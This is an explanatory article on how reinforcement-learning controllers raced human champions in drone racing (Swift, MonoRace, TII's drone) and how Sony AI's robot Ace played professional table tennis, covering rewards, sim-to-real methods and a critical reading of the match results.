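GT Sophy raced in the simulator it trained in, but a policy that races drones against human pilots has to control a physical aircraft whose battery voltage drops mid-turn and whose camera images blur. In first-person-view racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a course of square gates at up to about 100 km/h, wearing headsets that show video from an onboard camera.

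For years, autonomous drones raced very badly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top speed at the first autonomous drone racing competition, in 2016, was 0.6 metres per second, slower than walking. The 2019 champion drone reached 9.2 metres per second but still took almost twice as long as a professional pilot. In 2022, a learned controller called Swift won most of its races against three champion human pilots.

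### How Swift flies

Researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel built Swift. They raced it between 5 and 13 June 2022 in a hangar at Dübendorf airport, according to the University of Zurich's *Challenge Accepted*.

Swift's perception system works out where the drone is. A tracking camera combines its images with measurements of acceleration and rotation to estimate how the drone has moved, 100 times a second. Each estimate builds on the last, so small errors add up, and motion blur makes them grow faster. Swift corrects this drift using the gates. A neural network finds the gates' corners in the camera image, and because Swift has a map of the track, it can calculate the camera's position from where the corners appear. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, combines the two sources into a single estimate of the drone's state.

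The policy is a small neural network with two layers of 128 units. It receives 31 numbers: 15 for the drone's position, velocity and orientation, 12 for the corners of the next gate relative to the drone, and four for its own previous action. It outputs the total thrust and the rate of rotation about each of three axes. Human pilots give the same kinds of command with their sticks, and in both cases a conventional low-level controller turns the commands into motor speeds.

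As with GT Sophy, the main reward term is progress, measured here by how much closer the drone has come to the centre of the next gate since the last step. A second term rewards pointing the camera at the next gate. Keeping the gate in view improves the drone's estimate of its own position, though it doesn't directly increase speed. The other terms reward smooth commands and penalise hitting a gate or leaving the flight area.

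Training used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version of the policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. A hundred simulated drones flew in parallel for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Each run began at a randomly chosen gate, so training covered the end of the lap as much as the beginning.

### Fifty seconds of real flight

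A policy trained only this way would have performed poorly on the real drone. Part of the gap between simulation and reality is physical, because simple equations don't fully capture how air flows around a fast-moving drone. The rest comes from perception. A basic simulator gives the policy the drone's exact position, but the real drone has only an estimate, which is least accurate when it flies fastest.

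Swift's developers measured both kinds of error by running the first policy on the real drone. The policy flew the track using positions from a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that tracks the drone very accurately, while the drone recorded its own sensor readings. Three runs, about 50 seconds of flight in all, provided enough data.

The team measured perception error as the difference between the drone's onboard position estimate and its true position. This error looked random, so they modelled it with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives the simulator a range of plausible errors to draw from. The difference between predicted and measured acceleration was mostly repeatable, so the simulator looked up the five most similar recorded moments and combined their errors. The policy then trained for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator. A second round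 of corrections changed the lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

None of these recordings contains a label. They show only what the drone did and how far the simulator was wrong about it.

The correction made a large difference in simulated tests. Under ideal conditions every method finished the lap, and a classical controller was the fastest. When the developers added realistic aerodynamics or noisy perception, the classical controller and two learned policies without the correction failed to complete a lap. That comparison favoured Swift because only Swift had real flight data, so in one test setting the developers gave the other methods the same model of perception noise. Their completion rates rose, but only Swift finished reliably.

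### Twenty-five races

Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Swift's opponents were Alex Vanover, the 2019 Drone Racing League champion; Thomas Bitmatta, twice winner of the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, three times Swiss champion. They had a week of practice on the track and flew drones with the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift's. Swift's preparation also drew on the track, since its simulator's aerodynamic model was based partly on flights there.

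| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift lost four races by colliding with the opponent's drone, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. Excluding the eight losses to collisions, it won 15 of 17 races.

Swift's 15 wins in 25 races were a modest margin. If two racers were evenly matched, a given one would win at least that many about 21% of the time. The recorded times are better evidence of Swift's speed. It set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of Vanover's best. That lead was over three laps, not one as the University of Zurich's announcement says, and the best single laps differed by about 0.16 seconds. Over hundreds of laps, Swift's times were also lower on average and varied less than any pilot's.

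Swift took off about 120 milliseconds before the human pilots on average, and it also gained time in tight turns. In one of these, the split-S, the drone flies through an upper gate and then down and back through a lower one. The human pilots were faster entering and leaving this turn but slower overall. Swift's developers suggest that pilots plan at most about one gate ahead, while the policy learned from rewards that arrive much later. This is a reasonable guess, but the races did not test it.

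Swift had some advantages over the pilots. It responded in about 40 milliseconds, against roughly 220 for an expert pilot, and it measured its own acceleration, which a person standing on the ground can't feel. But the pilots had faster cameras, which sent 120 images a second, compared with 30 for Swift's.

The policy also had no information about its opponent, so it flew for the fastest expected time whether it was far ahead or far behind. It may therefore have taken needless risks in the lead and too few when trailing. The human pilots could slow down once they had a safe lead, and they could carry on after hitting something at full speed if the drone still worked. Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash, and its perception could fail when the light in the hangar differed from that in its training images.

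### Why learning beat classical control

Before Swift, most fast autonomous drones used optimal control, which computes the commands that minimise a chosen quantity, based on explicit equations of the drone's motion. In a race the natural choice is total time, but minimising it with the full equations takes hours of computing. Engineers therefore use a planner to work out the fastest trajectory beforehand and a controller to follow it during the flight. The usual controller is model predictive control (MPC), which predicts the drone's motion a short way ahead, finds the best sequence of commands, carries out the first one and then repeats the process.

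Song, Romero and colleagues (2023), in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, set out to find why reinforcement learning does better. The first classical method they tested, trajectory tracking, minimises a cost of the form

$$\sum_{k=0}^{N} \lVert x_k - x_{\mathrm{ref},k}\rVert_Q + \lVert u_k - u_{\mathrm{ref},k}\rVert_R$$

where $x_k$ is the drone's predicted state, $u_k$ the command, and the subscript "ref" marks what the plan calls for at that moment. $Q$ and $R$ set how heavily each kind of deviation counts. The reinforcement learning policy instead received, at each step,

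$$r_k = \lVert g_k - p_{k-1}\rVert - \lVert g_k - p_k\rVert - b\,\lVert \omega_k\rVert$$

where $g_k$ is the centre of the next gate, $p_k$ the drone's position and $\omega_k$ its rate of rotation, with $b = 0.01$. A collision cost 10, and finishing earned 10.

The tracking cost penalises the drone for being away from where its plan says it should be at each moment. If a weak battery leaves the drone a tenth of a second behind its plan at 20 metres per second, the reference point is two metres ahead. The controller lowers its cost by closing that distance, even if the quickest way cuts the corner and clips the gate. The progress reward doesn't depend on a schedule, so a drone that falls behind flies on to the gate from wherever it is.

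Contouring control, the other classical method in the comparison, lies between these two. It follows a planned path without a fixed schedule, balancing progress along the path against distance from it.

All three methods used the same simple set of equations for the drone's motion, either to plan and control or to train. Song and colleagues tested the methods in a simulation based on those equations, in a more realistic aerodynamic simulator and on a real drone. In simulation, they started each method from 50 random positions and added a 40-millisecond delay.

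| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulator | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulator | no laps, 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | no laps, 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

The percentages are success rates. The classical methods were faster when the equations were nearly right, as expected of plans computed from them, but failed when the equations were wrong. A time-optimal plan uses all the available thrust all the time, leaving none to correct errors, and trajectory tracking crashed the real drone straight after launch. Earlier teams had made the classical methods dependable by slowing them down. Tracking completed every lap at 6.12 seconds when its planner assumed less thrust than the drone had.

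Reinforcement learning could have won because it optimises better or because it had a better objective. To test these explanations, Song and colleagues trained a policy on the tracking cost that MPC uses. It followed the trajectory less closely than MPC did, so it was the worse optimiser. They then used the same algorithm to train two policies, one to follow the trajectory and one to make progress through the gates. In the realistic simulator, the tracking policy missed gates, while the progress policy passed through them all with more clearance from the gate edges.

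Song and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning's advantage lies in its objective. The evidence for this is good but incomplete, because nobody ran model predictive control (MPC) on the progress objective. They explain that classical methods can't optimise that objective because it is nonlinear and nonconvex (roughly, it has many false peaks where a solver can get stuck). Being able to use the better objective is therefore itself a merit of reinforcement learning.

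The same team also raced a policy against Vanover, Bitmatta and Schaepper in June 2022, in time trials on another track. After ten minutes of training, the policy set the best lap times, and its times varied less than the pilots'. Unlike Swift, it received its position from motion capture throughout. It flew closer to the gates than the pilots, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to the near-perfect position data.

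*Race to Recovery* (2026), which uses racing methods to design safety systems for cars, concludes that reinforcement learning is now the strongest demonstrated way to control a vehicle at the limit of its handling. That was a fair reading of the results up to 2023, but the later drone races make it harder to defend without qualification.

### MonoRace: one camera and a very small network

Swift raced in its developers' own arena, which had motion capture for collecting data. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League held a competition without these advantages. The organisers gave every autonomous team the same 966-gram drone, which carried one forward-facing camera and one motion sensor. They banned external positioning and did not let teams measure the track precisely. Each run was two laps through 11 gates in a hall 100 metres long.

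On 11 and 12 April 2025, a team from Delft University of Technology won the main time trial and then the knockout tournament against human pilots. Bahnam and colleagues describe their system, MonoRace, in a paper published in *Science Robotics* in October 2026. Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* wrongly dates the race to November 2025, but Tom's Hardware's *AI drone beats human champions for the first time* had covered the win by the middle of that year.

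MonoRace's policy has three layers of 64 neurons, with about 10,000 adjustable numbers in total. It receives 24 numbers describing the drone's motion and the next two gates. Unlike Swift's policy, it sets the four motors directly, 500 times a second, and runs on the drone's small flight-control chip. Removing the conventional controller between the policy and the motors cuts delay and eliminates a component that behaves unpredictably when the motors are near their limits.

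The policy learned to fly without labels and never saw an image during training. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots* that the team used a bare physics simulator without graphics, which ran very fast. The team did use labels to train a separate network that finds gates in the camera image. That network learned from 500 hand-labelled photographs and 3,500 artificial ones, made by pasting distorted pictures of gates onto backgrounds.

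The reward resembles Swift's, with terms added to fix problems found during development. One early policy earned a high reward by switching its motors between minimum and maximum almost continuously, but this overheated them, so the team added a penalty for large changes in the motor commands. It also penalised the drone for crossing a gate off-centre and for letting the next gate drift more than 60 degrees from the camera's centre line. For the slower, safer policies, the team capped the reward for progress so that flying faster than a set speed earned nothing extra.

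### Training on many slightly wrong drones

The Zurich team had narrowed the simulation-to-reality gap by measuring the simulator's errors. Delft relied mainly on domain randomisation, which leaves the errors in place and trains a policy that tolerates them. Before each simulated run, the computer draws new values for the drone's physical parameters, such as its drag, its motors' strength and their response time. If $\bar\xi_j$ is the measured value of parameter $j$, training looks for

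$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\mid\xi}\big[R(\tau)\big], \qquad \xi_j \sim \text{Uniform}\big[(1-\delta)\bar\xi_j,\;(1+\delta)\bar\xi_j\big]$$

This is the earlier reinforcement learning objective, also averaged over possible drones. With $\delta = 0.5$, the propellers may produce half the measured thrust for their speed in one run and one and a half times the measured thrust in the next. MonoRace's policy has no memory, so it can't identify the drone from several seconds of flight and has to fly in a way that works for nearly all possible drones.

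Training a network to fly drones of varying strength makes it slower, because a line that only the strong drones can hold will crash the weak ones. Delft's most cautious network, M23, trained with most parameters varying by 50% either way. For its fastest, M16, the team narrowed the range for the thrust coefficient to 15%. The numbers in the names are the approximate times in seconds for the two laps. The team also made M23 safer by training it on narrower gates. The real openings were 1.5 metres wide, but M23 trained on openings of 0.4 metres, with the drone simulated as a single point. A policy that stays within 0.4 metres has at least 55 centimetres to spare on each side of a real gate, less half the drone's width. M16 trained mostly on openings of 0.55 metres.

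Domain randomisation still needs measurements from the real machine, because the range of each parameter has to be centred on some value. The Delft team fitted its parameters to data from high-speed flights, and measured how the drone's mass was distributed by removing the propellers and throwing it so that it spun through the air. These measurements may partly explain why randomisation worked in Abu Dhabi when it had failed in simulated tests by Swift's developers, who had trained their randomised policy around an idealised model. Differences in perception could also explain it.

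The randomisation had to cover large differences between the simulator and real flight. On M16's fastest flight, the measured forces differed substantially from those predicted by the simulator's basic model, at times by more than 30%, but the drone stayed under control.

### Reading the knockout results

MonoRace's fastest run took 16.56 seconds by the team's onboard timing and 16.59 by the organisers'. The drone reached 28.2 metres per second, or just over 100 km/h. The autonomous entry from the Korean university KAIST flew the same model of drone with a planned trajectory and MPC. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives its top speed in the time trial as 43.2 km/h, which was enough for third place. The gap is large, but the two systems also differed in their perception, and the KAIST team chose methods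 that it could get working quickly.

In the knockout tournament, the Delft drone raced three human world champions in turn. The official times are less clear-cut than the headlines suggested.

| Round | Delft network | Delft time (s) | Human pilot | Human time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | M17 | 17.18 | Vicent | none |
| Semi-final | M16 | 16.59 | Killian | none |
| Final | M16 | none | Yuki | none |

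A missing time presumably means that the drone crashed or otherwise failed to finish. If so, the Delft drone and its human opponent never both finished a heat, and neither finished the final. Bahnam and colleagues report that their drone won the final but don't say how the organisers chose the winner. In the Zurich races, if both drones crashed, the one that had got further along the track won. A similar rule would explain the result, but this is a guess.

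The tournament still shows that MonoRace was very fast. The best time listed for a human pilot in any heat was 19.14 seconds, more than two seconds slower than M16. Even this comparison needs some care, because people don't always fly as fast as they can. Killian took 24.07 seconds in the heat his autonomous opponent failed to finish, but 19.71 seconds in a later heat that both racers finished.

MonoRace therefore flew a clean run on that track faster than any of the pilots there that day. The evidence that it outraced them is weaker, because it comes from three heats in which all three opponents failed to finish.

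### Fast networks and reliable ones

In Delft's own flight records, the more aggressive networks flew faster laps but finished less dependably than the more conservative ones. M23, the most reliable, completed 38 of its 43 flights (88.4%), and Bahnam and colleagues attributed most of the failures to hardware or to work still in development. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of its seven flights.

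These rates matter more in a knockout than in a time trial, where only the best run counts. If each flight succeeded independently at those rates, M23 would finish three heats in a row about 69% of the time and M17 about 36%. The second figure is very rough because it is based on only seven flights, but it gives an idea of the risk of entering a fast network in a tournament, where it may still win if its opponents crash too.

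The team ran each network 100 times in simulation, varying parameters by up to 30%. The simulated completion times closely matched the real ones, but the simulation was a poor guide to real crashes. All the networks, including the fast ones, finished about 90% of the simulated runs. The simulator always gave the policy an accurate position, whereas many of the real crashes began when the policy received a wrong one.

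Both of M17's crashes began with accelerometer errors. Hard turns combined with vibration pushed the sensor past its 16 g limit, which made its readings wildly wrong and threw off the position estimate. To correct for this, the team compared each reading with the acceleration predicted by its physical model, and used the prediction whenever the two differed too much. M17 then completed three out of three flights. In another set of ten flights, interference from a loose camera cable corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images. The drone could finish both laps with half its images damaged, but two of the ten flights ended in crashes.

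Randomising thrust and drag would not have revealed these faults, because the simulator did not model them. A success rate measured in simulation therefore covers only the kinds of failure that the simulator includes.

### A classical controller catches up

The competition also left open whether learning was necessary. In October 2025, *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, TII) reported races between professional pilots and a drone that used no reinforcement learning for control. The drone followed a precomputed trajectory with MPC, the design that had failed badly in Song and colleagues' tests.

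In the motion-capture arena where the team had developed the system, the drone used only its onboard sensors and averaged 4.65 seconds a lap. Three professionals averaged 4.71, 6.51 and 7.71 seconds. The fastest, South Korean world champion MinChan Kim, set the best single lap, at 3.84 seconds against the drone's 4.40. The other two were among the ten best pilots in the Drone Champions League, but their average laps took about 40% and 60% longer than Kim's. A claim that a drone is faster than professional pilots therefore means very little unless the pilots are identified.

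The harder test took place on a close copy of Swift's track, in a hangar without motion capture. The team gathered new images there to retrain the gate detector but had no exact positions for tuning the position estimate or the controller.

| Hangar results | MinChan Kim | Autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap (s) | 5.80 | 6.02 |
| Best lap (s) | 5.05 | 5.92 |
| Standard deviation (s) | 0.40 | 0.06 |
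| Laps | 63 | 45 |
| Crashes | 2 | 4 |

Kim was faster on average and much faster at his best. The drone's lap times were far more consistent, and predictable to within about a tenth of a second. Three of the drone's four crashes were collisions with Kim, who kept flying after two of them.

These results narrow Song and colleagues' claim without refuting it. Bosello and colleagues got MPC to work by producing a smoother position estimate and compensating for the delay between a command and its effect. They also planned as though the drone could lift only 3.8 times its own weight, although it could lift about seven times its weight with a full battery. A classical controller can evidently match most professionals if its designers leave a wide margin for error, but the margin makes the drone slower. When Bosello and colleagues tried trajectories with less margin, the sharpest turn on the first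 track became a point of failure.

### The 2026 final

TII's racing team met Kim again in Abu Dhabi on 21 and 22 January 2026, at the second A2RL drone championship. According to the organisers' press release, published by ITWeb as *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), TII flew the fastest autonomous lap, at 12.032 seconds, and Delft was second at 12.832. As in 2025, the rules allowed one camera and one motion sensor. The release does not say whether TII's drone used a learned policy or MPC, so the match is evidence about autonomous racing but not specifically about reinforcement learning.

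Kim and the drone each won four of the first eight races in a best-of-nine match. In the ninth, the drone hit a gate and could not continue, and Kim won the match 5–4.

*بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*, a match report in Khaleej Times, describes how Kim won. In the early races he often let the drone go ahead, flew clean lines behind it and waited for it to make a mistake. In the last race he pushed harder from the start, but stayed far enough back to avoid the drone's turbulence. These tactics suit a fast opponent that occasionally crashes, because a slower pilot still wins every race it fails to finish. Kim said the match was so tense that he could hardly breathe while flying.

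Aisha AlShehhi, a researcher on the TII team, told Khaleej Times that the main difference was the ability to recover. Kim had crashed during the match and kept flying, which the team's drone could not do. She added that unfamiliar lighting could interfere with the drone's camera and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors until it lost control. Three and a half years earlier, Swift had also been vulnerable to crashes and changes in lighting.

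Kim's win appears to be the most recent race between a human pilot and an autonomous drone. Autonomous drones also have difficulty racing each other. In 2025, Delft's MonoRace could not detect other drones and flew into another team's drone while lapping it, so Delft finished third in the four-drone autonomous race. Delft won the main multi-drone event in 2026. But in a four-drone race on the day of Kim's final, two drones hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and only one completed the track.

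## Ace: a table tennis robot against professionals

Table tennis depends more on the opponent than drone racing does, because each player tries to make the ball hard to return. In 2020 Sony AI, which built GT Sophy, began work on Ace, a robot arm that plays table tennis under competition rules. In April 2025 Ace beat three of five strong amateurs and lost to both of the professionals it played. It then lost all three matches against a man whose best world ranking is 296th. A year after the April matches, it beat Miu Hirano, a former world number five in women's singles.

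Ace has eight joints, two that slide and six that turn. Project leader Peter Dürr says in Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) that competitive shots need at least eight: three to position the racket, two to angle it, and three for the speed and strength of the shot.

### Measuring position and spin

Spin bends a ball's flight and changes its bounce, so a robot that measures only position will often misjudge where the ball is going. In competitive rallies, balls spin at up to 9,000 revolutions per minute.

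Nine cameras around the court locate the ball 200 times a second, to within about 3 millimetres. Three more devices, described in *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026), measure its spin. Each contains an event camera, whose pixels separately register changes in brightness within microseconds rather than once per frame. A telephoto lens enlarges the ball but covers an angle of less than two degrees, so two small mirrors turn continually to keep the ball in view.

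As the ball turns, its printed logo sets off events. A program guesses a spin $\omega$ and rotates every event back by the amount the ball would have turned since a reference moment:

$$x_k' = R(-\omega\,\Delta t_k)\,x_k, \qquad \omega^* = \arg\max_\omega \operatorname{Var}\big(I(\omega)\big)$$

Here $x_k$ is the point on the ball's surface where event $k$ occurred, $\Delta t_k$ is the time since the reference moment, and $R$ is a rotation. $I(\omega)$ counts the rotated events that land on each patch of the surface. With the right spin, the events pile up in the shape of the logo, and the counts vary a lot from patch to patch. At 6,000 revolutions per minute the ball turns once in 10 milliseconds, so a spin guess 5% too low smears the logo across 18 degrees in that time.

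This search is accurate but too slow for a rally. Hu and colleagues therefore ran it on recordings of 3,969 shots, some from a ball-throwing machine and some from elite games, and used its answers as labels. They trained a neural network on 2,233 of these recordings, and the finished system measures spin with a delay of 3 milliseconds. On the half of the test shots where the network was most confident, it differed from the slow method by an average of 8.8% in spin rate and 6.4 degrees in spin axis. Ace's perception therefore depends on labels, although a program produced them.

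### One policy, nine skills

During a rally, a policy turns these measurements into arm movements. *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (Bi, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes a version trained with soft actor-critic, the algorithm that GT Sophy's developers extended. This version learned entirely from single simulated shots, in which a ball arrives, the policy tries to return it, and the reward scores the result. But in Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026), the company's president, Michael Spranger, says that the robot plays against itself to improve, and Robohub also mentions self-play. These accounts may describe different versions.

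As in Sony's camera-based racing work, only the critic received exact information from the simulator during training. The policy learned to combine its sensor readings and anticipate the ball's path without separate training in either, although Dürr had doubted that this approach would work on a physical robot. Robohub reports that Ace recalculates its movement every few tens of milliseconds during play while avoiding collisions with the table and itself. Engineers can also enforce collision avoidance with a safety filter.

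Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) describes the policy that played the 2026 matches. It has nine skills, each combining one of three directions (left, middle or right) with one of three kinds of spin (topspin, backspin or "free", which presumably leaves the spin to the policy). The policy, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g)$, takes the skill $g$ as an extra input, so it can respond to the same incoming ball with nine different swings. Another part of the program draws a skill for each shot. In April 2025, Ace varied its play by switching between several networks.

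Peter Stone, Sony AI's chief scientist, distinguishes between skill, tactics within a rally and strategy over a whole match. He says the April 2025 version used reinforcement learning mostly for skill. Drawing from a set of skills varies Ace's play, but it doesn't by itself reveal which shots a particular opponent dislikes.

The team also changed the reward. As the training shots approached professional level, the robot had less time to react, so a new term encouraged it to move early. Sony AI describes the term in words that amount roughly to

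$$r_{\text{early}} \;\propto\; D\,\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta x}$$

where $D$ is the arm's dexterity when it hits the ball, $\Delta t$ is the time between the bounce and the hit, and $\Delta x$ is how far the robot's base moves during that time. If everything else is equal, a base that slides 10 centimetres after the bounce earns four times as much as one that slides 40. The policy therefore does best by getting the base nearly into place before the ball bounces.

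The time factor rewards waiting, with the stated purpose of leaving enough time to hit with full dexterity. It also discourages a habit the team disliked in earlier policies, which tended to hit the ball soon after the bounce even when stepping back would have made a better shot. Dürr says this habit "just emerged" from training and may have narrowed the variety of Ace's shots.

### Fitting the simulator to real matches

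A policy trained in simulation can only be as good as the simulated ball. Conti, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis*, improved three models: one for flight, one for the bounce on the table and one for contact with the racket. The flight model is

$$m\mathbf{a} = -\tfrac{1}{2} C_D\,\rho A\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\mathbf{v} \;-\; C_M\,\rho V\,\mathbf{v}\times\boldsymbol{\omega} \;+\; m\mathbf{g}$$

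The first term is air drag, the second is the Magnus force that makes a spinning ball curve, and the third is gravity. $A$ and $V$ are the ball's cross-section and volume, and $\rho$ is the density of air. The team let the coefficients $C_D$ and $C_M$ vary with speed and spin, and fitted the variation to recorded flights, whereas simpler models treat both as constants.

Racket contact is harder to write down, because the rubber has several layers and behaves differently near its edges. There the model starts from an equation for an instantaneous collision and adds a learned correction:

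$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{base}} + \beta(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the ball's predicted velocity and spin after the hit, and $\Delta$ is a neural network's estimate of the equation's error. The factor $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks when an impact is unlike those in the training data, so the model relies more on the equation where the network is likely to be wrong.

The data came from 277 games against amateur, elite and professional players, and included about 58,000 ball flights, 25,000 bounces and 11,000 hits by the robot's racket. To test the models together, the team simulated each shot from just before the racket hit the ball until the ball landed. The median error in landing position was 15 centimetres, compared with 37 for a standard set of models from 2011. Compared with the newer models used in Ace's April 2025 matches, the median error in flight fell only from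 9.7 to 8.1 millimetres, though the gains for racket contact were much larger. A quarter of simulated shots still landed more than about 25 centimetres from the real landing point, mainly because of errors in modelling racket contact.

Such errors matter more in a competitive sport than their average size suggests because, as Conti and colleagues point out, a skilled opponent will search for the balls that the robot handles badly. One error was noticed only when Ace faced stronger players and hit harder smashes. The model overestimated drag at high speed, so smashes that landed on the simulated table overshot the real one.

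### What the rewards did not supply

Dürr's statement that Ace learns "not from watching humans play" is true of its actions in a rally, because nobody demonstrated or labelled a swing, but not of the balls it practised on. According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, the simulated shots start from moments in recorded human games. For 2026 the team added shots from the April 2025 matches and from later internal tests against professionals.

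These recordings show the balls Ace has to return, but not how to return them. They are still hard to do without, because a simulator can produce any physically possible ball but can't predict which ones a professional will play. Sony AI concludes that Ace has to face progressively stronger players to collect experience of how they play. Training therefore needs examples of realistic situations instead of correct answers, and collecting those examples still takes skilled people.

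Ace's serves came from search algorithms rather than reinforcement learning. In April 2025 the team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best of many candidate motions, here scored on qualities such as speed and spin. For 2026 the team switched to Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts how competitive a serve will be. The search tries motions that have high predicted scores and differ from earlier ones, then uses the results to improve the model. The simulator also varied the ball toss, which eliminated serves that worked only with one exact toss. The team then tried the remaining serves on the real robot and discarded those that failed.

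A score guides this search, so it needs no labels either. But it produces prepared motions, whereas the rally policy has to respond to each incoming ball. This difference affects how much of Ace's success one can credit to reinforcement learning. Sony AI (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together won eight from theirs.

Bi and colleagues also used labels to train the predictor that forecasts the ball's path. They trained it by supervised learning on more than 100,000 real trajectories, where the label for each moment was what the ball did next. They then replaced the simulator's forecasts with the predictor's, without retraining the policy. On 200 recorded shots by professionals, successful returns rose from 81 to 117. The tests replayed recorded shots, so they don't measure match performance, but they show how much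 a policy trained on rewards can gain from a component trained on labels.

### A year of matches

In April 2025, Ace played five elite players and two professionals. According to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, the elite players had more than ten years' experience and had competed in regional or national championships in Japan, while the professionals played in the Japanese professional league. ScienceAlert reports that Ace won seven of 13 games and three of five matches against the elite players. Against the professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, it won one of seven games and lost both matches.

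In December 2025, Ace beat two more elite players and one of the two professionals it played, Mayuka Taira. From February to April 2026, it played only professionals, in best-of-three matches.

| Opponent | Date (2026) | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won–lost | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao (woman) | 17 February | 195 | 3–0 | no |
| Shiomi (woman) | 26 February | 32 | 3–1 | no |
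| Ono (man) | 4 March | 296 | 0–3 | no |
| Shiomi (woman) | 18 March | 32 | 2–0 | no |
| Okano (man) | 18 March | 179 | 2–0 | no |
| Kihara (woman) | 25 March | 13 | 3–0 | yes |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 25 March | 99 | 1–2 | yes |
| Igarashi (man) | 25 March | 211 | 1–1 | yes |
| Hirano (woman) | 21 April | 5 | 2–0 | yes |

Ace won 17 of the 24 matches. It won 13 of 14 against women and four of ten against men, so Sony AI's statement that Ace can consistently outperform professionals fits the first group and not the second. (Men and women have separate world rankings.)

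Hirano thought that Ace could reach the top ten among women and about 50th among men, whose stronger serves and greater power might break through its defence. The estimate for women is plausible, since Kihara and Hirano ranked 26th and 31st in April 2026 and Ace lost only one game to them in total. The estimate for men looks generous. Ace lost every match to Ono, then ranked 357th, and won one of two against Igarashi, ranked 223rd, though it beat Okano, ranked 193rd, twice.

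Ace won ten of the 14 earlier matches, which had no external umpires, and seven of ten with them, so their absence made little visible difference, although the opponents were different. The format may matter more, because best-of-three matches give a person less time to work out an unfamiliar opponent than the best-of-five matches that Ace lost to professionals in 2025. Four games also ended 11–10 or 10–11, which implies that a single point decided them, whereas the usual rule is that play continues from 10–10 until someone leads by two.

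It is also unclear how much of the improvement since 2025 came from learning, because the results reflect changes to both the training and the robot. The team enlarged the policy to about 4.5 million parameters, roughly double its earlier size, and updated the reward, the physics and the serves. It also took more than four kilograms off the robot, fitted stronger motors to two joints and cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5.

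### How fair was the contest?

John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, told the Associated Press that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques". He objects in the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* that a person with two eyes has little chance against cameras all round the court. Semafor's *Robot beats elite human players at table tennis* adds that Ace has no legs and so doesn't have to keep its balance. External cameras are common in this field, however. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that the table tennis robots at a humanoid robot competition in August 2026 relied on ten external cameras.

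Spranger replies that the team deliberately kept Ace's speed and reach comparable to a skilled athlete's, because it would be easy to build a machine that hit the ball too fast to return. The 2026 measurements support this. Ace hit the ball about as fast as the professionals did, and with less spin than their most heavily spun shots.

Ace reacts much faster than humans, though, taking 20.2 milliseconds from sensing to movement, compared with about 230 for elite players. A ball moving at 20 metres per second travels 0.4 metres before Ace responds and 4.6 metres, well over the length of the table, before a player does. Players therefore have to start moving before they have fully seen the shot, relying on cues from the opponent's body and racket, while Ace can wait and measure the ball. A test with added delays, like the one GT Sophy's developers ran, would show how much Ace's results depend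 on quick reactions.

The matches also took place on Sony's own court, and the team had fitted its racket model to Ace's particular rubber, racket and ball. Dürr calls Ace superhuman at reading spin and reacting, which seems reasonable, but Ace is not superhuman at table tennis, because several of the people it played beat it.

### Hard to read, but not impossible to exploit

Taira said after losing that Ace was very hard to predict and showed no emotion, so it was impossible to sense which shots it disliked. Hirano described the same difficulty. Against people, she tries to guess what they expect and puts pressure on them when they seem discouraged, but Ace simply carried on after a mistake. She also noticed that it moved early, stopped and then hit, so she had little idea where the ball would go. The reward for moving early, which the team introduced to save time, may have contributed to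 this.

Ace draws a new skill for each shot, partly to keep opponents guessing, Sony AI says. Suppose Ace wins 70% of points when its opponent moves the wrong way and 40% when the opponent moves the right way. If it always aims left, the opponent will learn to cover the left and Ace will win 40%. If it chooses left or right at random with equal probability, it will win 55% whichever side the opponent covers. Game theorists call this random choice a mixed strategy, and drawing a new skill for each shot has a similar effect.

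Ace also surprises opponents for other reasons. Dürr attributes its unusual reactions to training in simulation instead of copying people, so opponents can't rely on habits learned from playing humans. SlashGear reports that Ace's winning shots also look much like its ordinary ones, whereas people usually win points with shots stronger than their average.

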